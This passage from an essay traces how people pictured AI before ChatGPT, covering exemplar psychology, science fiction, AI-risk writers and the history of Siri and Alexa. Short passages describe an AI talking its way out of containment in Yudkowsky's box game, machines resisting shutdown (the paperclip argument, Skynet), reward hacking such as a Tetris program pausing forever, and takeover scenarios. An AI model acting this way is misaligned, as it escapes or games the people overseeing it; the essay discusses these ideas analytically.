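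In experiments that Ward and four colleagues published in 2002, students designed hand tools for an intelligent alien species. The researchers told about half of them that the aliens had no arms, legs or other limbs. Of these students, 72 per cent still reported starting from particular Earth tools, compared with 64 per cent of students who had heard nothing about the aliens' bodies. But they changed how the tools were held. Only 23 per cent gave their tool a handle, compared with 73 per cent in the other group, and 39 per cent added a mouthpiece so that an alien could hold a tool such as a hammer in its teeth.

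Čapek did something comparable when he gave the factory manager in *R.U.R.* a robot typist. He replaced the human typist with a robot but kept the job and the desk. A writer who starts from an office worker when imagining how a machine might do office work will tend to give the machine fingers.

Telling students to let their imagination run wild and not to feel tied to real examples did help. When Ward's group asked for imaginary fruit, 48 per cent of students given this instruction reported relying on real fruit, compared with 66 per cent of those given no special instructions and 62 per cent of those told to be as creative as possible. There is also some evidence that reflection helps. *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* describes an experiment in which people saw a set of abstract shapes and invented another member of the set. Those who had to explain their thinking before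 and during the task gave more imaginative answers.

*AlienBench* (2026), a test for language models, gave the original alien task to both models and people. On its scale of departure from Earth animals, the human sample averaged 1.93 and the models averaged between 2.16 and 6.88. Most of the models showed the effect, but less strongly than people. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because features missing from a description do not count as departures, and a person who writes two lines will leave many features out.

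### Which exemplar comes to mind

The model predicts that, of all the things they know, people will copy those that come to mind most readily. Ward's group tested this in 2002. Thirty students each listed the first 20 animals they could think of. Another 71 students, who had not seen the lists, imagined a planet very different from Earth and drew an animal that lived there. After handing in their drawings, they wrote about what had influenced them.

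The lists gave four measures of how accessible an animal was, meaning how readily it came to mind:

- Output dominance, *D*, is the number of people who listed the animal.
- Rank, *R*, is its average position on the lists where it appears.
- Output precedence combines the two. An animal scores 20 points for first place on a list, 19 for second and so on down to 1 for twentieth, with nothing if it is missing, and the researchers added up its points across all the lists. This total equals *D* × (21 − *R*).
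- Dominance/rank, the other combined measure, is *D* divided by *R*.

Dogs, for example, appeared on 27 of the 30 lists at an average position of 2.37. Their precedence was 27 × (21 − 2.37), or about 503, and their dominance/rank was 11.39. Cats appeared on 28 lists but slightly lower on average, so they ranked just ahead of dogs on precedence and behind them on dominance/rank.

Of the 71 students who drew aliens, 45 named at least one specific Earth animal as a source. Together they named 32 kinds of animal, 29 of which were on the other students' lists. Excluding humans, the correlation between an animal's accessibility and the number of students who used it was about 0.7 on both combined measures, where 1 would be a perfect match. The drawings were as uniform as those of 1994. About 99 per cent of the creatures had a standard sense organ, 97 per cent had a standard limb and 91 per cent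 were symmetrical.

Accessibility is easy to confuse with typicality, so Ward's group had other students rate the animals for typicality, familiarity and several other qualities. The raters considered lions better examples of an animal than dogs, but eight students had based an alien on a dog and only one on a lion. Once the researchers allowed for accessibility, none of the ratings helped to predict which animals people would use. By the same reasoning, the Terminator could dominate people's ideas about AI just by coming to mind first, even if nobody considered it a good example of AI.

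These correlations do not settle how people invent new creatures. Students who named no Earth animal gave their aliens eyes, limbs and symmetry about as often as students who did name one, so people can include those features without copying a particular animal. Jern and Kemp (2013), in *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation*, proposed that people's knowledge of a category is a probability distribution over its possible members. On this account, an imagined animal can have legs because most animals do. Under Ward's model, people imagining AI would modify one famous machine, whereas under Jern and Kemp's they would blend all the machines they know. Either way, someone who in 1995 knew only fictional robots and mainframes would have been unlikely to imagine ChatGPT.

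Humans were an exception. Only one student in 30 listed "human" as an animal, but 12 of the 71 based their alien on a human, more than used any other animal. Ward's group suggested that people contrast animals with humans when listing Earth's animals, but contrast alien life with all life on Earth, including humans, when imagining another planet. Alternatively, people may build their whole idea of animals around themselves.

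An experiment that Ward and three colleagues published in 2000 bears more directly on AI. They had students rate how central various attributes are to being human, then had other students draw an alien, telling some of them that it had one of those attributes. Students drew more humanlike aliens when told that the alien was intelligent, was emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs, all rated as central, than when told of a less central attribute or none. Arms brought humans to mind just as readily as opposable thumbs did, but only the thumbs led people to draw more humanlike aliens.

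The phrase "artificial intelligence" contains one of the attributes that had this effect. The experiments therefore give some support, at least for creatures, to the Royal Society's suggestion that humans are the model for intelligent beings. Multivac does not fit this pattern, perhaps because writers in the 1950s could start from a real, well-known computer rather than a person.

### A worked example for "artificial intelligence"

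The same measures would work for any category. For example, a researcher in 2015 could have asked ten people to write down the first five examples of artificial intelligence that came to mind. Every number in this table is invented. Because each list has five places instead of 20, the precedence formula becomes *D* × (6 − *R*).

| Example | People who listed it (*D*) | Average position (*R*) | Precedence | *D* ÷ *R* |
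|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Terminator | 8 | 2 | 32 | 4 |
| HAL | 5 | 2 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Siri | 6 | 4 | 12 | 1.5 |

More people in the example thought of Siri than of HAL, but only after they had run out of films, and Siri ranked last on both combined measures. If the researcher then asked similar people to picture an AI from 2060, Ward's model predicts that more of them would start from the Terminator than from Siri. Those who started from the Terminator would probably keep its body and change the details, perhaps making it white and friendly.

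The order in which people list examples depends on the cue. If the researcher had asked for things you can talk to that aren't alive, Siri might have come first on every list. This would explain why a man who asks his phone to time his eggs draws a silver humanoid when someone mentions AI. He knows both machines, but only the humanoid comes to mind when he hears the term.

All of this is an inference. Ward's students imagined animals, tools and fruit, categories for which everyone knows dozens of real examples, and nearly all the students were young Americans taking psychology courses. In 2015 few people could have named 20 real AI systems. A machine is also something that people build for a purpose, so a person might reason from the purpose and never think of an exemplar. The tool experiment suggests that people don't readily do that, but a hammer is a long way from a language model. (Researchers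 later collected people's drawings of AI, which test the idea more directly.)

### Fictional evidence

Science fiction had surprisingly little influence on the aliens that students imagined in the 2002 study. Only 19 per cent of their statements mentioned influences other than Earth animals, such as science fiction books and films. Fiction probably had a larger influence on how people imagined AI, because the students could model their aliens on animals they knew, while people in 2002 had no real thinking machine to use as a model.

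Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, complained in 2007 that more than half the time he raised the subject, the first response was "Oh, you mean like the Terminator movies", or the same with *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this generalising from fictional evidence. People treat a film as a historical case, even though hardly anyone believes it is a forecast. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films, but people ask whether AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* much as they might ask what led to the fall of some Italian city-state.

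Part of his argument was that storytellers and forecasters have different aims. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom had pointed out, a film in which humanity suddenly dies out with no warning would be dull, even if that were likelier than a war that humans win. Correcting for this preference for conflict would not be enough, though, because an author can never say "I don't know". A forecaster can give one outcome a 30 per cent chance and another 20 per cent, but a novelist has to choose a particular weapon for the hero, and every such choice adds a detail for which there is no evidence.

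Yudkowsky made the same point with information theory, in which one bit of evidence halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If a future as detailed as *The Matrix* is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible futures, it would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow these to four, and only two more to identify the right one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to establish which possibilities deserve serious attention. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put us all in capsules, as in the film, has skipped that step, and even a firm "no" leaves the other possibilities unexamined. Journalists would ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, and picking either one meant accepting that these were the only options.

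Yudkowsky thought the worst effect was that other people's imaginations stop us using our own, which is close to what Smith and Marsh had found with their sketches and made-up words. He did not exempt himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about enhanced intelligence, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character's medical condition.

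His evidence was a collection of conversations. He did not count how often people make the mistake or measure how much it changes their judgement. His account of how a film can set the terms of a discussion is persuasive, and the experiments on examples make it more so, but it does not show how much of the public's thinking about AI came from films.

The usual reply is that a story can serve as a thought experiment, which needs no evidence that certain events will happen if it shows what would follow from an assumption. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. People come to harm by eating ice cream and climbing rocks, so the commenter argued that a robot that obeyed the law strictly would have to lock everyone in a padded cell and forbid childbirth. This is a real objection to a proposed rule,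 and the commenter reached it through short stories. Another commenter warned that people who read no science fiction reinvent bad science fiction, picturing the future as the present with jetpacks and silver jumpsuits.

skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, went further and defended the Terminator comparison itself. The worry about AI rests on two premises, that machines may become more powerful than people and that they may not share people's goals, and both are in the film. Critics often object that real AI would not hate humanity. But in the film Skynet, the military computer that starts the war, does not hate anyone either. It attacks because it regards people as a threat, and in the sequel because they try to switch it off. skluug grants that the time-travelling assassin is absurd, but thinks that people who ask whether AI will be "like Terminator" are asking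 about Skynet.

This is a good defence of the film's reasoning about motives, but it does little to defend the film's picture of the machine. The two premises are general claims that do not depend on the casting, so a viewer can examine them apart from the story. The metal skeleton is a particular image with no supporting argument. People can keep the premises and discard the skeleton, although the experiments on examples suggest that many would find this difficult.

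### Why some people had no picture

Ward's students had to draw something, but someone who hears about AI on the news may think of nothing in particular. The path-of-least-resistance model explains little about such cases, beyond implying that a person who knows no examples of a category has nothing to start from.

Construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed from the late 1990s, offers a possible cause. According to the theory, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, that happen to people unlike themselves, or that seem unlikely. Someone moving house next year thinks about making a fresh start, but the day before the move she thinks about boxes and tape. An AI of the distant future would be far away in time and, for many people, also improbable, so under the theory we would expect answers like "computers will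 be much cleverer", with no mention of a screen or of what anyone would type.

The theory has done badly in recent tests. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, described an attempt to repeat 20 randomly chosen published studies with two and a half times the original numbers of participants. Nineteen failed to replicate. Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask (2026), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, worked with laboratories around the world on four tests, one for each kind of distance, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. They found "limited evidence" for the theory's predictions and called the results a critical challenge to it. In the test of social distance, the effect was the opposite of what the theory predicts. When they accounted for some answers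 sounding more pleasant than others, it shrank to almost nothing (0.006 of a standard deviation).

People's ideas about distant events may still often be vague, because people usually know less about such events and have less reason to work out the details. Neither explanation needs a special law about distance. Construal level theory also fits poorly with the other half of the public, who imagined AI as a robot. Someone who draws a silver humanoid with glowing eyes has a very concrete idea of something distant and improbable.

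The other candidate is the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named in 2002. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. Many had felt that they understood a zip until they had to explain what makes the teeth lock together. Ratings fell more for devices than for film plots or facts such as the names of capital cities. People can tell at once whether they know the name of a capital, but they mistake familiarity with a device for understanding because they can see its parts and use it without trouble.

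This illusion has held up better in later studies than construal level theory. Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, found in 2006 that many people could not correctly draw the pedals, chain and frame of a bicycle. Other researchers have found the same kind of overconfidence about government policies. But in three attempts published in 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio could not reproduce one extension of this work, a well-known 2013 finding that people became more moderate in their politics after trying to explain how a policy would work.

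The illusion helps explain why people don't notice a gap in their understanding, but it is less useful for explaining how the gap arose. The commuter of 2019 has read the words "artificial intelligence" hundreds of times, and they feel as familiar as a zip. She discovers that she has no idea what AI would do at her desk only when somebody asks her to describe it, and before 2022 few people had reason to ask. Even then, she can't check her answer against the real thing, as Lawson's cyclists could by looking at a bicycle.

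## What writers on AI risk pictured, 2000 to 2022

Yudkowsky belonged to a small group of philosophers, programmers and bloggers who thought about advanced AI more or less full time, mostly because they feared that a machine much smarter than people would do terrible harm. They had little patience with the Terminator, but for about twenty years their own pictures of AI were as unlikely as the films to include a pupil asking her phone about fractions.

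### The brain in a box

People in the field still call the best-known of these pictures the "brain in a box in a basement". *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the usual version, which it associates above all with Yudkowsky. A small team with modest computers writes a program that at first seems unimpressive. The program can improve its own code, and because each version is better at this than the last, the improvements get larger. Within days, weeks or perhaps months, it becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything. Its makers have not worked out how to make it care about people, nobody else has prepared for it, and everyone dies.

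The idea of a machine that designs better machines goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war and wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion". Good also advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*. The idea that a small team would build such a program came from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found in 2000. Its founders at first meant to build one themselves.

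Hardly anyone talks to the machine in this story. Yudkowsky did act out one kind of conversation in a game he devised in 2002. He played an AI shut inside a computer, someone else played its guard, and they typed messages to each other for at least two hours while he tried to talk his way out. The first two guards let him out, and he has never published what he said to them. On screen, the game would have looked much like a chatbot session, but the guard's whole job was to refuse to release the AI, and he had no use for its help.

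### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Nick Bostrom gave the field its standard list of types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, notes for an online group that was reading the book, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, perhaps for decades, in pursuit of some objective. (Bostrom also discussed "tools", programs that don't pursue goals at all.)

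In *Janus' simulators*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander (2023) illustrates the types with global warming. Someone asks an oracle how best to stop it, and the oracle replies with a plan. Someone tells a genie to write and send an angry letter to the coal industry, and the genie does so, then waits. A sovereign, which Alexander calls an agent, already has the goal of stopping global warming and pursues it without further instructions.

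All of these machines might be equally clever. Grace suggests that they differ in how far the machine follows its own goals and how much say people keep while it works. Bostrom thought that each type could more or less do the others' work, since an oracle's owner could ask what a sovereign would do next and then do it, so he compared them as ways of keeping control. An oracle looks safest, but its owner could misuse it. Yudkowsky doubted that an oracle could do without goals. A man who glances at his watch and says "7:30" does not feel that he is pursuing a goal, but he bought the watch, learned as a baby to turn his head, and wanted to answer. A machine that finds good answers to hard questions would likewise have to steer its own thinking towards them.

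The oracle comes closest to ChatGPT. But Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that building one that could answer ordinary-language questions on any subject was "an AI-complete problem", meaning that whoever solved it would in effect have solved all of AI. If so, open-ended conversation would arrive at about the same time as AI's other abilities, without several years in which millions of people chatted with a machine that could write a sonnet but got sums wrong. Bostrom also thought that whoever could build such an oracle could probably build an AI that understood reasonably well what people meant as well as what they said. That claim has held up better, since chatbots usually cope with badly worded requests.

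One member of Grace's reading group tried to match the types to existing machines. He listed pocket calculators and Google's search engine as oracles, industrial robots and satellite navigation as genies, and automated trading systems and self-driving cars as sovereigns. He left out Siri, which had been on iPhones for three years and was a genie in a small way, since it carried out a command, such as setting a timer, and then waited for the next. This was one reader's quick list, and he may simply not have thought of Siri, even though he was looking for everyday examples and Siri could talk.

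### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early writing on nanotechnology, doubted that advanced AI would be a single machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, he started from the fact that AI developers were making programs for particular tasks. He expected this to continue until there was a service for almost any task, including developing new services. Each service would have a limited job, time and resources. A family who wanted a house might get drawings from one service, a check of the structure from another and a list of costs from a third, and then decide for themselves. AI research could still speed up enormously as services did more and more of it, without any program needing a plan for the world.

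Drexler's picture is much more commercial than Bostrom's, but it missed how general a single program would be. The same language model can check the costs of a house, translate the contract and write a poem for the housewarming, without a separate service for each task. Later developments fit his picture better, since developers now often set several AI agents to work on parts of a job and have one check another's results. Still, someone who read Drexler in 2019 would have expected a large catalogue of specialized services, and would have had little reason to picture one text box that took any request.

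### Why the pictures had no users

Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, places the oracle in a "strategic AGI typology". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as versatile as a person.) The typology sets out which broad types of advanced AI might be possible or wise to create, and what strategic situation each would suit. One entry beneath it describes an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. According to its summary, it may be possible to build such an oracle safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world. By that standard, a program that helped with everyday tasks, such as softening an email to a landlord, would hardly have deserved an entry.

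The abstraction was deliberate, and there was a good argument for it. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. This is true whether it has legs, a loudspeaker or neither. Anyone who wants conclusions that hold for every possible design should therefore leave out the screen and the person in front of it, much as Turing left out the body. A member of the reading group defended this approach by pointing out that theorists had found important quantum algorithms long before anyone built a notable quantum computer.

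Another member replied that those theorists had exact models to reason about, while the people discussing *Superintelligence* did not. He described his own mental model as something like a classic chess program that searches through possible moves, with a lot of unspecified improvements, and he wasn't sure he had kept human traits out of it. This is close to what Ward's students did with dogs. The chess program was a sensible starting point in 2014, and for several years afterwards the most famous AI systems also played games, learning by trial and error to win at Go or video games. Such a program has a goal and an opponent, and it never needs to talk. Someone who imagines a vastly more capable version will picture a machine that outmanoeuvres humanity, and probably won't think of a tutor.

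Others in the group noticed the gap. One was puzzled that people thought of advanced AI as "like humans, only more so" rather than like software, only more so. When Grace asked how readers felt about discussing such distant things in so much detail, someone answered that the trouble was "the not talking about near and practical things".

### "Simulators"

In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous writer Janus published an essay called "Simulators". It was mainly about GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released in 2020, and argued that the field's existing categories did not fit it.

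People generally used GPT-3 by typing the beginning of a text for it to continue, which is what it was trained to do. That training rewards matching the text, regardless of whether the text is true or what effects it has. So if the text so far sounds like a fool wrote it, a foolish answer may be the best continuation.

Astral Codex Ten compares GPT-3 with Bostrom's genie, oracle and agent. GPT-3 was a poor genie, because it did badly when Alexander told it to write a poem about trees. It was also a poor oracle. Alexander repeats Janus's story of a user who asked a question and got a stupid answer, then got a clever one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it. The model had been able to give the clever answer the first time, but the first prompt had not called for it. GPT-3 could be called an agent whose only goal was to complete the text, but Janus thought this as empty as calling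 physics an agent whose goal is to make things happen according to physical law.

Janus's own term was "simulator". The laws of physics determine how a stone falls without being a stone, and in a similar way the model predicts how a text will continue, including what its characters will say. One model can play Darth Vader, a romantic novelist or a patient schoolteacher. Alexander had assumed that ChatGPT was different, because OpenAI had used human ratings to train it to give helpful answers, which seemed to have made it a real oracle or genie. After reading another blogger, nostalgebraist, he came to think that ChatGPT was still a simulator, and that the ratings had trained it to play a helpful and honest assistant nearly all the time.

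Janus had not seen this coming either, and also tried to work out why so few people had. In 2015 small neural networks could produce fake Shakespeare one letter at a time. Janus was thrilled by them but never asked what would happen if the predictions kept getting better. "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling", a 2016 Google paper, gave speech recognition and translation as the reasons to build better models. The earliest discussion Janus could find was a short 2019 post by Gurkenglas, who suggested letting a model write one half of a Turing test transcript while a person wrote the other, which is roughly how a chatbot works. Gurkenglas wanted to use this method to imitate AI safety researchers and have the imitations solve the problem of AI safety.

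"Simulators" describes the GPT-3 of 2022 very well and its successors less well. Alexander wrote that a pure text predictor would not turn into an agent however good it became. He may be right, but companies soon stopped selling pure text predictors. They trained models further by rewarding them for solving mathematical problems, writing working code and finding things on the web, and these models now work on a task for hours. Alexander had allowed for something like this when he warned that a simulator might play an agent with bad goals. People disagree about whether it is still useful to call such a system a simulator playing a character, and the answer probably depends on how much of its behaviour comes from the later training.

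### Byrnes's defence of the box

Byrnes reports that by 2025 most AI safety researchers thought the brain in a box either extremely unlikely or already refuted. Large language models had come from big companies with enormous data centres, had improved publicly over years, and seemed fairly well-behaved. Byrnes accepts all this but thinks it irrelevant, because the old picture was about superintelligence. In his opinion, language models will never become superintelligent, and he expects superintelligence to come from some other kind of AI that learns the way a brain does.

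His main evidence is the brain. The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, built from instructions that fit into a rather small genome, and people have used essentially the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets. He argues that a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning must therefore exist, and that nobody has found it yet. He guesses that a program using it could learn to think at a human level on a single gaming graphics card. Once the program did anything impressive, it might need no more than 30 person-years of further work to become superintelligent, a project small enough to fit in a basement.

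Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the good behaviour of chatbots is no reason to expect the same from a brainlike AI. A language model learns from human writing, so it mostly does what people would do in similar circumstances and picks up a good deal of ordinary decency. A brainlike AI would learn from rewards. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queueing leads to ice cream, but it would not come to feel that pushing in was wrong. It would also follow its reward to the letter. Byrnes mentions a real program that learned to play Tetris and avoided losing by pausing the game for ever.

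Byrnes argued in 2025 that a long search doesn't show that there is nothing simple to find. He was responding to the objection that somebody would have found such a powerful method by now. He pointed out that nobody had yet proved the Riemann hypothesis, despite a million-dollar prize, and that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier, though he gave wheels on suitcases as an exception.

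Alexander agrees that a new kind of AI could come soon. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which a wait that has already lasted *t* years has a *t* ÷ (*t* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more. Nine years had passed since the invention of the transformer, the design behind large language models. The chance of waiting at least three more years for an equally big advance is therefore 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of a breakthrough within three years. The chance within nine years is 50 per cent. These estimates are weak evidence because they extrapolate from a single interval. Alexander has a stronger argument against the idea that advanced AI will be built in a basement. He thinks that if someone found a better method, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly run it on the vast computers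 it already has.

Byrnes is right that the arrival of chatbots doesn't refute a forecast about what comes after them. But in defending the forecast this way, he concedes that it didn't cover the years in between, when most people first encountered AI.

### A future written one year at a time

One member of this circle, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), did describe the years in between. In *What 2026 looks like*, he wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued this way to 2026. He published the essay in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

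The table shows what he wrote about chatbots and assistants. The outcomes come mainly from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which he revisited the essay.

| Year | Kokotajlo's scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Companies train their models to chat. The chatbots are fun but erratic, and not much use for anything important. | ChatGPT came out in November, and people soon used it for work and homework as well as fun. |
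| 2023 | Everyone talks about AI and argues over whether it has common sense. Sales repay the cost of training within a year or so. | Largely right. OpenAI's sales were running at about $2 billion a year by December. |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and growth slows. Companies build nothing much bigger. | Companies did train bigger models, and the number of users kept rising. |
| 2025 | Developers get better results by letting models work for longer before they answer. Training on games such as Diplomacy starts to produce agents. | Right about working for longer. Agents came from training on mathematics, code and web research, and an AI had already played Diplomacy well in 2022. |
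| 2026 | AI assistants finally work. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and some have an AI friend who plays video games with them. | Assistants arrived, and more than a billion people use AI. The gaming friend did not catch on, partly because processing video is so expensive. |

The details in Kokotajlo's scenario are often more accurate than its dates. In the scenario, chatbots for fun and assistants for errands are separate products until they merge in about 2024. People ask the merged product whether to wear shorts and whether a cover letter sounds professional, and they tell it to order toothpaste. Millions of times a day, they also ask chatbots whether the chatbots have feelings. Kokotajlo expected companies to try to make their chatbots deny having any, then relent because users found the denials boring. He now calls that prediction partly right. His clearest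 failure was on propaganda. He predicted that the internet would split into rival political territories, each with its own AI, and nothing on that scale has happened.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario that "he got it all right", then lists some of the misses. That verdict is generous, and Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he worked with Kokotajlo on the later scenario that the post introduces. Kokotajlo also graded his own scenario, and he says he was lucky with the exact years. One good scenario doesn't show that the method is reliable, particularly without others from 2021 to compare it with. Kokotajlo accepts that a detailed story is far less likely to come true than a single claim, as Yudkowsky had argued about films.

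Still, two features of his approach probably helped. First, he started from GPT-3 and kept asking what someone would obviously do with it next. A program that predicts text can be trained to chat, a program that chats can write notes to itself while it works on a problem, and several such programs can check one another. He does not seem to have got the idea from existing chatbots, because the day after publishing he added a note saying he had just learned that China had ten million chatbot users. Second, he wrote about every year in order, so he had to include ordinary people. He says he only thought to ask what chatbots would say about themselves when he reached the year when everybody was talking to them. The story of the box begins when the program takes off, so people telling it don't have to imagine that year.

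Kokotajlo still had the older fears, and his unfinished draft for 2027 ended with AI taking over the world. In a note he added after the release of ChatGPT, he wrote that a month earlier he had felt "mildly bad" about giving chatbots such a large part.

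## Siri and Alexa: what talking assistants taught their users, 1987 to 2022

Kokotajlo predicted chatbots by reasoning from GPT-3, which hardly anyone outside the field had tried. Most people could have started from Siri, which Apple had put on its phones ten years earlier, or from Alexa, the assistant in millions of speakers Amazon had sold. If they failed to imagine a machine they could talk with, they did so despite having a crude one on their phones. Apple had even shown what a better assistant might be like in a 1987 depiction, 24 years before it released Siri.

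### Talking machines before and after Siri

In 1987 Apple made *Knowledge Navigator*, a roughly six-minute film about a computer it could not yet build. A university professor comes into his study and opens a tablet that folds like a book. The computer's assistant, a young man in a bow tie, appears in a corner of the screen and reads out the messages: a student wants more time for an essay, and the professor's mother has rung about a birthday party. The professor has to lecture that afternoon on deforestation in the Amazon, so he asks for new articles on the subject, then for one he only half remembers, by a "Dr Flemson or something". The assistant works out that he means John Fleming of Uppsala University and finds the article.

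The professor says Fleming's 2006 article came out about five years ago, so viewers later worked out that the story takes place in 2011. Apple introduced Siri in October of that year. The date was luck, but Apple also got much of the assistant's form right. The professor speaks in ordinary, sloppy sentences about ordinary work, and the assistant can handle them. But it mostly fetches things, much like the computer in *Star Trek*, and nobody suggests that it might write the lecture.

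Psychologists soon had some evidence that people would take to such machines. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University collected their experiments in *The Media Equation* (1996). In one, a computer taught students some facts, tested them, and displayed praise for its own teaching. The students then rated the computer. Those who did so on the same machine gave it better marks than those who used another machine or a sheet of paper, seemingly out of politeness, though they denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that people respond to computers much as they respond to other people.

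*Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) cites a 2003 experiment in which people put more effort into a conversation, and said more about the relationship, when they thought their partner was human. The paper also observes that research on talking computers had shifted towards giving them bodies. Justine Cassell built Rea, an on-screen estate agent who gestured as she spoke, and other researchers built Max, a museum guide who made small talk and pulled faces. Researchers who had thought about conversation for years often assumed that a computer would need a face and hands to talk naturally.

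Siri came from a military research programme. In 2003 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began funding CALO, the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes. SRI International, a research institute in California, coordinated some 300 researchers trying to build a program that could learn how an office worker handles email and meetings and then take over part of the job. In 2007 SRI set up a company to offer the public a simpler assistant. Apple bought the company in 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone 4S the next year. Amazon released the Echo, the first speaker with Alexa, in 2014. By 2018, 146.6 million American adults had tried an assistant on a phone and more than 50 million had tried one on a smart speaker, according to Voicebot's *Voice Assistant Consumer Adoption Report* (2018).

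Spike Jonze's film *Her* opened in December 2013. Theodore, a lonely man in a near-future Los Angeles, buys an operating system that has a voice but no body and names itself Samantha. Samantha sorts his emails, corrects his writing and keeps him company through an earpiece on the train and at the beach, and the two fall in love. Late in the film he asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment, and she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 others and is in love with 641 of them.

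No other well-known film came as close as *Her* to predicting advanced AI. Samantha is a consumer product, she will discuss anything, and she can hold thousands of conversations at once, which hardly any earlier fictional machine could do. But Jonze overlooked that Samantha could do Theodore's job, and Theodore's company still pays people to write personal letters for customers who can't find the words.

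Jonze has said that the idea for *Her* came to him in the early 2000s, years before Siri existed, when he tried a simple ELIZA-style chat program on a website. It thrilled him for about twenty seconds, and then he saw how it worked.

### How an assistant handled a request

*What can I help you with?* (Cowan, Pantidi and colleagues, 2017) describes the steps assistants of the time took to handle a request such as "Wake me at seven tomorrow".

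1. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text.
2. Language-understanding software works out the intent, meaning the command that the speaker most probably wants. Here it is "set an alarm". The software also looks for the details that the command requires, which designers call slots. An alarm has a slot for the time and another for the day.
3. A dialogue manager checks the slots. If the speaker had said only "Set an alarm", it would choose the question "What time?" and wait for an answer.
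4. The assistant passes the details to the clock, which sets the alarm.
5. The assistant puts the time into a stock sentence, such as "Your alarm is set for 7 a.m.", and a synthetic voice reads it out.

Learning from data helped the assistants handle speech and guess the user's intent, but people drew up the list of possible intents and wrote the replies. An essay in Post45, a journal of literary criticism, draws on interviews with dozens of these writers between 2018 and 2022. Some had been playwrights, poets or comedians. They might spend a day thinking of a hundred ways for Siri to say hello. The software could insert a name or a line from Wikipedia, but it composed almost nothing that Siri and Alexa said.

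Companies had considered letting assistants generate their own sentences, but they thought the available systems were too erratic, and their lawyers worried that courts or the public might treat an assistant's remarks as company statements. Because of this caution, by the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, phone assistants were a poor guide to what the best laboratories could do with language.

A good designer could make the slots feel like a conversation. Post45 reproduces an example by Cathy Pearl, who later promoted conversation design at Google. A customer tells a pizza app that he wants to order some pizzas, and when it asks how many, he says two. The app creates a separate set of slots for each pizza and keeps asking about size and toppings until it has filled them all. He can answer in almost any order. But if he asks which pizza would suit a guest who has just had a tooth removed,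 the app can help only if someone anticipated the question.

When the software could not find a clear intent, it might fall back on keywords; otherwise, it usually offered to search the web. In early 2020 the essay's author told Siri about an upcoming talk, inserting an irrelevant "weather" mid-sentence, and got the local forecast. When "weather" came at the end instead, Siri introduced itself.

Follow-up questions were especially hard. With 1,000 commands, there are 999,000 ways to follow one command with a different one, too many to script individually. Designers scripted a few likely sequences, and the assistant treated most requests as if they were the first. One of Luger and Sellen's interviewees asked Siri for the day's weather, then said "What about tomorrow?", and Siri offered to search the web for those words.

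### What users learned

Fortune (2016) reported a survey by the research firm Creative Strategies in which 98 per cent of American iPhone owners had used Siri at least once, but only 3 per cent had used it in public. Cowan and colleagues cite the same survey as finding that 30 per cent used it regularly. In the passage quoted by the Apple news site MacTrast, however, the percentage applies only to people who actively used Siri, 70 per cent of whom did so only "rarely or sometimes". Regular users were therefore probably a little under 30 per cent of iPhone owners.

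Use did not grow much as the products improved. Verto Analytics' *Rise of the Machines* (2017) estimated that Siri lost 7.3 million monthly users, nearly 15 per cent of the total, in the year to May 2017. CivicScience's *Voice Assistants Are Everywhere But Not Getting Any More Use* found that 48 per cent of Americans had never used a voice assistant, a share that had barely changed since the end of 2018. These are market researchers' estimates, and they don't explain why people lost interest.

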